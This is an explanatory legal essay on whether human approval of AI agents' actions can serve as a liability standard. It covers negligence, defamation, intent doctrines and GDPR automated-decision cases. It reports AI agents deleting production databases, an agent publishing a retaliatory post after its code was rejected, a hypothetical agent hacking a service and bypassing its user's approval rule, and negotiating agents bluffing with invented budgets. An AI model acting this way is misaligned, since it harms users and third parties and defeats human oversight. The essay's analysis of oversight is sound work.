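# Human Approval as a Legal Standard for AI Agents Without Intentions

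## What human approval is, and what the law could ask of it

Human approval is an arrangement under which an AI agent may not carry out certain actions until a person has agreed to them. Software companies have built it into their products, Singapore's government recommends a version of it, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It matters to lawyers in particular because much of the law depends on what a person meant or knew, and an AI agent may have no intentions in that sense, although it can delete data, spend money, publish accusations or help select targets. If a person has to decide before the action happens, a court has at least someone whose conduct it can judge. Whether approval controls the risk, and whether it should be a legal standard, depends a good deal on the kind of action.

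Take a single request. A developer has told a coding agent to clear away some duplicate servers. After a few minutes the agent stops and displays a command, `terraform destroy`, which will delete the servers and a database along with them. Under the command is a choice: approve or refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes prompts of this kind, before every command or file change, as the default setting of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. (In August 2026 Anthropic began moving individual and team plans to an automated check.)

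Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes a real evening in February 2026 that came close to this. Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to create new ones. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and had the agent delete the duplicates while he fetched the old archive. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. The agent then announced a `terraform destroy` as the cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it run. The command deleted the platform's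 database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it a day later.

### Agents, actions and the person's place

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a given goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside the system. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that plans a holiday, books the flights and hotel, and downloads the boarding passes. An *action* is one step with an outside effect, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. Unpacking the archive was an action because it replaced a file, and so was the deletion, but listing the servers was not. The *provider*, here Anthropic, makes the AI system available, and the *deployer*,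 here Grigorev, puts it to use.

With a *human in the loop*, an action does not happen until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With *advance authorisation*, a person sets the goal and the limits before the agent starts, for example "delete anything in the test account and nothing elsewhere", and then leaves instead of approving each action. Many products mix these arrangements. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes four levels of human involvement, one of which requires approval only for critical steps such as deleting a database.

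Grigorev was on the loop. He answered no formal request for approval, and in his timeline he attributes the loss to an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's confirmation question. An *approval point*, a place fixed in advance where the agent must wait for a person's decision, might not have saved the database, because he would have read the same command with the same mistaken belief about what it covered. His consent would have been a *nominal approval*, which is approval by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to refuse. But earlier that evening he had caught an error because the screen listed what Terraform was about to create, so a list of what it was about to destroy might have helped him catch this one too.

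### Why intention matters

*Mens rea* is the state of mind, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness, that some legal rules require before someone is liable. One such rule, which covers deleting data, is the US computer-crime statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5). As published by govinfo, it punishes anyone who knowingly sends a command and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. The next clause covers reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Hall Approved's *United States v. Michael Thomas* describes a conviction for intentional damage. Thomas, upset that a company had fired a coworker, spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files and disabling backups, and the repairs cost over $130,000.

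As on Grigorev's evening, files and backups were lost. A jury could convict Thomas because he intended the damage. Suppose instead that an agent wipes a customer's data while tidying up. The user intended no damage, the provider's staff had never heard of the customer, and the agent has no legal personality, so nobody can prosecute it, whatever goes on inside it.

An approval requirement would involve a person in the action, but that person might not have the knowledge that an offence requires. In a Law Commission example quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, a company lets an AI system write to investors and "no humans checked the outputs before they were sent", so no employee knew that the statements were false. A reviewer might have known. Grigorev, however, knew exactly which command would run but not what it would delete. An approval like his would do little to help a prosecutor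 who has to prove knowledge of the harm. Knowledge requirements also give companies a reason not to check what their AI systems do, since a company that doesn't check can avoid knowing about the harm. Recklessness offences reduce that incentive only where a prosecutor can show that the company was aware of the risk.

Other rules do not depend on the defendant's state of mind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not the manufacturer's intent or knowledge. Destroyed data, such as a family's photographs, count as damage unless the owner used them for professional purposes, as a firm would use its course database.

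A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and a provider could argue that a user who clicked "approve" on a deletion was at fault. If a third party approved it instead, such as an employee of the firm that held the photographs, the provider still owes the family the full amount.

An *objective standard* is a legal test that compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the actor thought. It falls between requiring intent and imposing liability without fault. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed judging AI agents by such standards, the most familiar of which is negligence.

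### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. The law firm Slaughter and May lists the usual requirements in English law as a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. The *standard of care* is the set of precautions that negligence law requires of someone in a given position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, concluded that existing concepts of this sort can largely deal with AI harm in England and Wales, in a statement covered in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

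How much care is enough? The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), and the dispute there happened to be about whether a human attendant had to be present. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor and struck a tanker, whose propeller holed it. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant, the bargee, had left 21 hours earlier and nobody aboard noticed the leak. Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

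*B* < *P* × *L*.

The court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. It left open whether anyone had to be there at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

Hand wrote of *adequate* precautions, and the court's division of the loss shows that a supervisor's absence counts only for harm his presence would have prevented. The court saw no reason to think that the men who re-tied the barge's lines would have listened to a protest from the bargee, so it did not hold his absence against the owner for the collision. But the bargee could have prevented the sinking, so the owner bore a third of that loss.

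For approval, the corresponding quantity is the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer or an automated check stops. In a hypothetical case, one agent command in 10,000 would destroy a database worth $100,000, so *P* times *L* is $10 per command. A developer paid $90 an hour needs 20 seconds to read and answer each request, so *B* is 50 cents. Approval then saves more than it costs only if the reviewer catches more than 5% of the harmful commands, because catching 5% saves just 50 cents per command. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

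Each review is worth more when the agent asks only about risky commands. If only one command in a hundred can delete anything, and the agent asks for approval only for those, each request carries an expected loss of $1,000. Even the tired reviewer then saves $50 per request on average, at a cost of 50 cents.

The same comparison applies to precautions that need no reviewer and to those that other parties could take. After his loss, Grigorev switched on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of the startup PocketOS. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the company's Jer Crane complained that the hosting firm's interface let one call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. The hosting firm may have been the party that could have prevented the loss most easily.

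### Four legal uses of approval

A legislature could make approval *a condition for acting*. It would then be unlawful for an agent to delete a customer's records without a person's approval, even if the deletion did no harm, and a deployer without enough reviewers could not use the agent for that work. A careless approval might still satisfy the condition, unless the statute also defined proper approval.

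*A design duty on the provider* applies earlier, when the product is built. The provider would have to let a person see what the agent is about to do and refuse it. Shipping the product without that ability would be a breach, whatever any user later clicked. Such a duty can also help an injured person in court. Under the EU directive, a court presumes a product defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage in question, and the defendant then has to rebut the presumption.

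Without any new statute, a court can treat approval as *evidence of reasonable care*, much as the Second Circuit treated the bargee. The weight of that evidence then depends on the quality of the review. A deployer has a good defence if its reviewer had time, saw a list of the affected databases and had refused requests before, while a log of 400 approvals at two seconds each would help the other side.

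A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects from liability anyone who has taken specified precautions. If approval is the specified precaution, a deployer who obtained it is not liable and the customer bears the loss. Businesses would gain certainty, and the Law Commission notes that legal uncertainty about AI can make insurance hard to obtain. But if a click is enough for immunity, deployers have a reason to get approval in whatever way takes the least effort. The EU directive has a much narrower protection, for a manufacturer who proves that the defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. A provider could not use it merely because a user had approved the action.

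Whichever use lawmakers choose, they also have to decide whether to word the requirement as a rule or a standard. "Approve every payment over $500" is a *rule*. Everyone knows in advance what it requires, and an auditor can check compliance from a log. But some of its errors are predictable. Two payments of $450 need no approval, while a tenant's usual rent of $600 needs it every month. "Effective oversight" is a *standard*, which leaves a court to decide afterwards what the circumstances called for. The court can examine whether an approval was merely nominal, whereas even a nominal approval satisfies the payment rule. But deployers learn what the standard required only after something has gone wrong.

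Hand reviewed about a century of decisions on absent attendants and found "no general rule", because the danger varied with the place and the time. But his own holding, limited to daylight working hours in a busy harbour, is close to a rule. Courts could refine a standard for AI agents in the same way, though the products would change many times before the courts finished.

### The person who approves

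Several well-known weaknesses lower the catch rate. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare events as a watch goes on, and it mainly affects someone on the loop. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention from answering many approval requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. That figure alone does not prove fatigue, since most commands are probably harmless, but the testers' falling catch rate also suggests it.

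In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation gradually erodes the skills its supervisor needs. The more the system does, the less practice the operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this "irony of automation" also applies to AI agents, and that developers who supervise coding agents become less familiar with the code they must review. Their evidence on agents is still early. If they are right, a law that requires a competent approver may reduce the number of competent approvers over some years. Grigorev avoids the problem by now reading every Terraform plan and running every destructive command himself, though this takes more time.

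### What differs from one action to the next

People often consider *reversibility* first, and it depends on more than the command. Grigorev's deletion was reversible only because Amazon had kept a copy. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily move, with one that sends emails to outsiders. *Speed* determines whether watching is any use; the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A larger *number* of actions increases the burden of approval and tires the person giving it. *Severity* is the *L* in Hand's formula.

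Who is harmed also matters. A developer who approves a risky command on a private project endangers their own work, but Grigorev's students had homework on the platform, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted that risk.

The remaining feature is whether anyone could have *foreseen* the action. Negligence law generally does not hold people responsible for harm that a reasonable person would not have foreseen. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the UK taskforce's conclusion that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. Approval points have a similar limit, because someone has to choose them in advance. Most engineers would require approval for `terraform destroy`, but far fewer would have thought to require it for unpacking an archive, the step that turned a clean-up into the loss of the platform.

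## The proposal to judge AI agents by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose applying objective standards to AI programs across the law. A court could then judge an action like the deletion of Grigorev's database without finding a state of mind behind it.

### From missing intentions to reasonable care

In free speech law, copyright and criminal law, liability often depends on what the person who caused the harm intended. Ayres and Balkin believe that current AI programs do not have human-like intentions. A company that replaces an employee with a program might therefore escape liability for conduct that would have been unlawful if the employee had done it on purpose. Ayres and Balkin think that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

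They place responsibility for the harm on the people and companies that design, deploy, and choose to use the program. The program itself is not responsible, because it is a technology that some people use and that affects other people.

The law already has two ways to deal with intentions that are missing or hard to prove. It can ascribe an intention, as the law of intentional torts (deliberate civil wrongs) does when it treats people as having wanted a result they knew was substantially certain to follow from their actions. Or it can ignore intentions and hold conduct to an objective standard, as negligence law does. Ayres and Balkin would use both. Where necessary, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people behind a program would instead have to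 meet a standard of reasonable care. Some existing duties are stricter than reasonable care. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, owes clients the highest care, and a company that gives a fiduciary's work to a program would owe the same.

Ayres and Balkin do not spell out when ascribing an intention is necessary, and their own two applications rest almost entirely on reasonable care.

The people behind a program could be liable in three ways. First, a firm whose agent answers customers' messages, for example, would be liable for what the agent does on its behalf, much as an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. Second, the firm would be liable if it was careless in supervising or training the agent, and a designer would be liable for a careless design. Third, a company that hosts a program for others to use would have to make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would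 know that it may cause harm.

Human approval helps the firm against only some of these claims. An employer who watched an employee closely is still liable for that employee's negligence on the job. By the same reasoning, a firm that approved every message could not use that approval as a defence to a claim that the agent wronged a customer while acting for the firm. Approval could defeat a claim of careless supervision, though, and it might count in favour of a host that built it into the product.

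### Why people get more protection than software

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law sometimes uses subjective standards, which depend on what a person actually thought, to protect human liberty. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This rule leaves some false and damaging statements unpunished, but a rule stricter on speakers would also deter people from saying true things about powerful people. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Counterman v. Colorado* when it required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the defendant understood the fear the messages would cause.

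Fear of a lawsuit does not silence a program, and a program has no political liberty to lose, so Ayres and Balkin conclude that the reason for subjective standards does not apply to programs. They consider the objection that the public has a right to *receive* what programs write, and reply that defamation law does not excuse a malicious speaker just because an audience wanted to listen.

That reply leaves out the people who run the programs, who can be frightened by the threat of liability. A provider that has to pay for careless falsehoods about politicians may also block true statements about them, and its users would then lose speech that the actual-malice rule was meant to protect. Negligence requires only reasonable precautions, which limits the problem. Ayres and Balkin offer no evidence on how much true speech a cautious provider would block.

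### Defamation and copyright

Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it invents several, with dates. It makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. Ayres and Balkin also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because a journalist is expected to investigate before publishing and a model does not work by investigating. They compare the model to a badly designed product. Its designers should choose training material with care, test the model, filter out harmful output and keep safeguards up to date. They should also warn users, but a warning does not excuse careless design, and designers are responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

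Unlike the AI agent, the person who wrote the prompt has intentions. If that person publishes the output, ordinary defamation law applies, with two additions. Writing a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, true or not, counts as actual malice. Users must also take reasonable steps to verify the output before they pass it on. Ayres and Balkin expect this duty to relax if models become reliable enough to trust.

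In copyright the gap is narrower, since infringement does not require intent. But "willful" infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, and a model cannot infringe wilfully. Ayres and Balkin suggest that AI companies should be able to claim fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed copying, only if they have taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement, such as filtering out long copied passages, checking what users paste in, and removing material when its owner asks. They liken this to a safe harbour, which would protect a company even if some copying got through.

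### What approval would add

Ayres and Balkin do not propose human approval. Their copyright safe harbour relies on filters and takedowns, and nobody reads the output before it appears. The closest their essay comes to approval is the user's duty to verify facts before publishing, which a user could fail to meet even after clicking a button to approve the output. Approval is one possible requirement of careful supervision, and filters, spending limits and backups are alternatives.

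Unlike a filter, human approval puts a person behind the action whose knowledge and intent a court can assess. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group of more than 20 Singapore lawyers, academics and officials, shows when such a person is needed. When an agent does what its instructions say, a court can look to the intent of the person who gave them. When it departs from the instructions or carries them out in an unexpected way, there may be no human intention behind the specific act. An approver sees that act after the agent has devised it and before it happens.

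An approval point also lets a court ask what a person knew when they approved the agent's action. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about a trading program, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code. That may work for a program that follows fixed rules, but an agent may do things its programmer never considered.

If requiring human approval works, Ayres and Balkin's reform looks less necessary. The law could keep its rules about knowledge and purpose, and the protection they give to speech, because a person would again decide on every important action. That person would also have a reason to be careful, since the action would count as their own.

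### A false accusation, approved unread

Imagine that Dana runs a website reviewing local tradespeople. Her agent gathers news about them and writes posts, but needs her approval to publish them. In one post, it writes that a roofer, Martin Hale, was convicted of fraud in 2019. The person convicted was a different Martin Hale. Dana's screen shows "Publish weekly update (1,100 words)?" and she clicks approve without opening the text.

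A similar incident reportedly happened in February 2026, without a human clicking to approve it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts a software maintainer's report that a coding agent published a personal "hit piece" after the maintainer's project rejected its code. The agent's operator had allowed it to blog and had not reviewed the post.

Dana knew that a post would go out, but not that it accused anybody, let alone falsely. Her click therefore supplies an intention to publish, but not the knowledge of falsehood that an actual-malice rule concerns.

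This hardly matters for Hale because, as a private person, he only has to prove negligence, and on almost any view it is careless to publish a post unread when the software that wrote it is known to invent facts. But Dana would have been just as careless if she had let the agent publish by itself. The click mainly helps Hale prove his case, because a log can show that she had the draft in front of her for two seconds before she clicked.

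If Hale were the mayor, he would have to prove actual malice. Dana did not know the accusation was false, so he would have to show that she was reckless. In the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Defamation law defines it differently, but the speaker's awareness matters there too. Dana was bored and had no suspicion about this particular post.

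Hale's lawyer might then try *wilful blindness*, a doctrine that Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), describe as equating deliberately avoiding knowledge with having it. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't. The doctrine fits Dana poorly because she skipped the text to save time. It would fit her well if readers had complained about two earlier false accusations and she had stopped opening drafts to avoid finding a third.

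The result may depend largely on which act the court examines. Suppose Dana knows that about one post in a hundred contains a false accusation. The probability for any one post is low, but over 500 posts, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A court that examines her decision to run the site this way could say that she was practically certain to defame someone, which resembles the substantial certainty from which tort law ascribes intention. For recklessness, Gervais and Nay favour this wider view and would examine the decision to deploy the system. The wider view needs some limit, however, because at sufficient volume even a tiny error rate makes harm practically certain, and every large provider would count as intending it.

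Ayres and Balkin's scheme might also protect Dana better if she approves a text without reading it than if the agent publishes without her approval. If the agent publishes by itself, she is someone who deployed a program, and she has to meet a standard of reasonable care. If she clicks approve, she looks more like a human publisher, to whom the ordinary rules apply, including actual malice when the target is the mayor. Ayres and Balkin's duty to verify weighs against this result, because it covers what a user reasonably should have known. But they do not say whether that duty would displace actual malice when the plaintiff is a public figure, and a legislature could not simply remove the actual malice rule, because it is constitutional.

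Human approval can supply the knowledge an AI agent lacks, but only if the approver reads and understands the draft. Rules that depend on knowledge give approvers, like companies, an incentive not to look. Dana's position against the mayor would have been worse if she had opened the draft, doubted it and published it anyway. A reasonable-care standard removes that incentive because failing to read counts against her. Approval therefore works better alongside an objective standard than as a replacement for one.

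Dana's click does not much reduce what the provider owes if Ayres and Balkin are right that warnings do not excuse careless design. Clicking through prompts is a foreseeable misuse. Yao would require an agent to describe any high-risk act and get confirmation first, but Dana's prompt described only the length of the post. If it had read "This post says that Martin Hale was convicted of fraud. No court record found", more of the fault would be hers. Yao also thinks that a user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode may bear a larger share of the fault if the waiver was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. But general permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover invented accusations against a third party.

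Yao also draws a comparison with prescription drugs. A manufacturer can discharge its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor. Similarly, an AI provider might rely on a lawyer or clinician to check output if it gives them the sources and the uncertainties. Dana is not a professional investigator, and the provider did not give her the sources or the uncertainties.

Dana's agent asked for approval, but the agent in a hypothetical discussed by IMDA's working group did not. A user called Alice tells her assistant to get permission before any high-impact action, then asks it to book a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other customers' documents. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised a high-impact action and would normally have consulted her, but she was asleep and the class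 might fill up. Alice had required approval only through an instruction in a prompt, which the agent could disregard. She neither knew of the hack nor intended it. The group doubted that a non-technical user could reasonably be expected to watch such an agent constantly.

### Do agents really lack intentions?

If agents have intentions, or the law can sensibly treat them as if they did, human approval does not supply a missing intention. Gervais and Nay argue that the law has never needed to look inside minds. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. For Gervais and Nay, the useful question is when treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular legal rule.

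They ran two experiments to show that agents behave in ways that courts treat as evidence of intent in people. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers obstructed it with missing software, permission errors and corrupted files. The agent changed its methods, sometimes switching programming language, but never changed its goal, even in trials where it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, two agents always reached agreement, and they bluffed by citing budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

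The server result shows that an agent can stick to an assigned goal, which is evidence of organised behaviour but little evidence of whether the agent foresaw harm to anyone, as many legal rules ask. The bluffing is more relevant because an invented budget ceiling is a false statement made to gain an advantage, and no human chose to make it. An approver who saw the offer would also have to know the real budget to notice the lie.

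Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional: how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design induces people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The answer can differ between doctrines, so the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. They would not ascribe criminal intent to a machine, because punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed. In criminal cases they would look at the humans involved, for example whether a company consciously released a system into a risky setting without adequate safeguards.

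Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI cannot have intentions because it has no mind. This is a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin would ascribe intentions to programs where necessary. Both pairs of authors ultimately hold people and companies responsible.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), depart further from Ayres and Balkin. They would place legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights or personhood, and would require designers to make the agents refuse illegal actions in high-stakes settings. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that is advantageous. They think the case for their proposal is strongest in government, where officials and the state often have immunity and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter lawbreaking.

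Many legal duties involve a mental state, so O'Keefe and colleagues must answer the objection that AI agents have none. They reply that an intention may largely consist of a disposition to act towards some end, which software could have without experiencing anything. Failing that, courts could impute mental states by rule, for example by treating an agent as knowing whatever information it received while working on the task. Or lawmakers could drop the mental element and ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. This last option is very close to Ayres and Balkin's proposal.

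Suppose Dana's agent had opened a court record giving the convicted man's date of birth, and also had the roofer's date of birth. Under the imputation rule, it "knew" that these were different people, and a law-following agent should have refused to publish, no matter what Dana clicked. If it had seen only a news story with the name, it would have had less reason to refuse, and a person who knew the roofer might have judged better. An agent's written reasoning could help establish what it took into account, but O'Keefe and colleagues and IMDA's group both caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

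Ayres and Balkin's conclusion that AI agents should be judged by objective standards depends little on their premise that agents lack intentions. Even an agent with intentions would not have the political liberty that subjective standards protect, and the people who deploy it would still be the ones who could pay. The premise matters more to the argument for human approval. If a court can treat the agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the deployer, an approver is not needed to supply a state of mind, and approval can be justified only by the harm it prevents.

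### Existing law, delegated authority and the autonomy defence

Some lawyers doubt that AI agents require a new legal theory. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products and that negligence and products liability can deal with them after some adjustment. Developers should bear most of the responsibility because they can usually prevent defects most cheaply. A user's share should grow with their ability to understand the risk. For example, a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should bear more responsibility than someone riding in a self-driving car. By that standard, Dana should bear more responsibility for her click if she knew how often her agent got people's histories wrong.

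Most of IMDA's working group likewise thought that the common law could handle many cases. They were less confident that victims could prove their cases, because many companies contribute to one agent and it is hard to reconstruct what went wrong. They also disagreed about unforeseeable actions. Negligence law generally requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so Dana could not avoid liability by saying she never expected a mix-up between two men called Hale. Some members went further and argued that everyone who uses an agent has accepted the risk of unpredictable behavior, because everyone knows agents behave that way.

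Herbosch borrows one adjustment from medical malpractice that suits approval well. When it is uncertain whether proper treatment would have saved a patient, some courts award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor's fault caused it. Suppose Dana's fault was failing to review the draft, that a careful review catches 30% of false accusations, and that Hale lost $100,000. If he has to show that a review would probably have prevented the loss, he gets nothing, because 30% is below 50%. Under the "loss of chance" approach, he gets $30,000. Without some such rule, the worse reviewers are at catching errors, the less legal risk there is in having no reviewer.

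In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue that legal duties should depend less on whether a human is nominally in the loop than on who gave the system its power to act. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior review should take on legal duties by making that choice, beginning with a duty to limit the agent's authority in advance. They would still require human review at clear thresholds, but would not count a nominal approval. Dana would then owe a duty from the day she gave her agent the password to her site, and clicking to approve without reading would not discharge it.

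California has addressed the narrower question of whether a defendant can blame the AI. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, enacted through a bill known as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, though Air Canada had tried a similar one. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

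Under the California rule, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims. Two business groups objected that the bill might keep out relevant evidence about causation or other people's fault, and the legislature later amended it to clarify what defendants could still present. As enacted, the section preserves other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Dana's provider therefore could not argue in a California court that the agent defamed Hale on its own initiative, but it could still point out that Dana approved the post. This gives providers another reason to show users an approve button.

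All of these proposals need a person or company to hold responsible, and sometimes there may not be one. *Governing agentic AI*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan about agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. Rajagopalan tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against such agents and finds that each fails because there is no one to hold responsible. Rajagopalan proposes a remedy that draws on the rules for ships, aircraft and drones, and includes registering agents, requiring financial cover for the harm they do, and having a way to suspend them. An approval requirement has the same problem as the five doctrines, since it needs someone to receive the request.

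## Automated decisions about people under European data protection law

European courts have already dealt with approvals like Dana's. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions about people that software makes alone. Companies have replied that their staff were involved, so courts up to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have had to decide what counts as involvement. The disputed decisions concern matters such as loans, jobs and benefits. An organisation can usually reverse them formally, but a driver whose account reopens after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income.

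### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. An AI agent that reads job applications and sends out the rejections would fall under Article 22 if no human took part.

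In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU treated the rule as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although it is worded as a right. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The CJEU requires the same minimum from national laws that authorise automated decisions. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

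The legal effect of human involvement depends on whether it comes before or after the decision. If a bank employee takes a real part in refusing a loan, Article 22 does not apply. If software refuses the loan under one of the exceptions, the decision is still automated, and an employee's review after the applicant complains is a safeguard.

Involving a person beforehand also frees the organisation from other duties. People subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has limited that right to decisions that Article 22 covers. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm may play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020. The Amsterdam reading gives a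 company good reason to add a human reviewer and to choose the cheapest one.

### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. When the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, OQ went to court, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

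Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score, but SCHUFA argued that a score only informs somebody else's decision. The CJEU disagreed, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision about the applicant when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way.

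The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one because it would not have made a decision, and the bank had never seen how the score was calculated.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU took its account of how banks behave from the referring court. A score that lenders often overrule might fall outside Article 22, and the CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement does not prove that the lenders' staff were careless, because diligent loan officers with an accurate score would also follow it nearly every time. The CJEU could leave open whether staff were careless because it asked how much the score mattered to the applicant, which does not depend on how hard the loan officer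 thought.

The judgment's reach is less clear when one organisation handles the whole process. If an employer's own agent ranks the applicants and a manager picks from the top of the list, the employer can explain both steps, so the gap that concerned the CJEU is much smaller. A court would then probably have to ask whether the manager really took part in the decision.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

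The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question eight months earlier, in three linked rulings of 4 April 2023 on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the procedure Uber relied on. Software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to examine facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment in the case, adds that the two had to agree.

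This looks more careful than most approval prompts, and the lower court accepted it, but the appeal court did not, at least for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anybody had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the court had no examples or figures for drivers the team spoke to between a first block and a final decision. Fountain Court (2023), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers' side, quotes the finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

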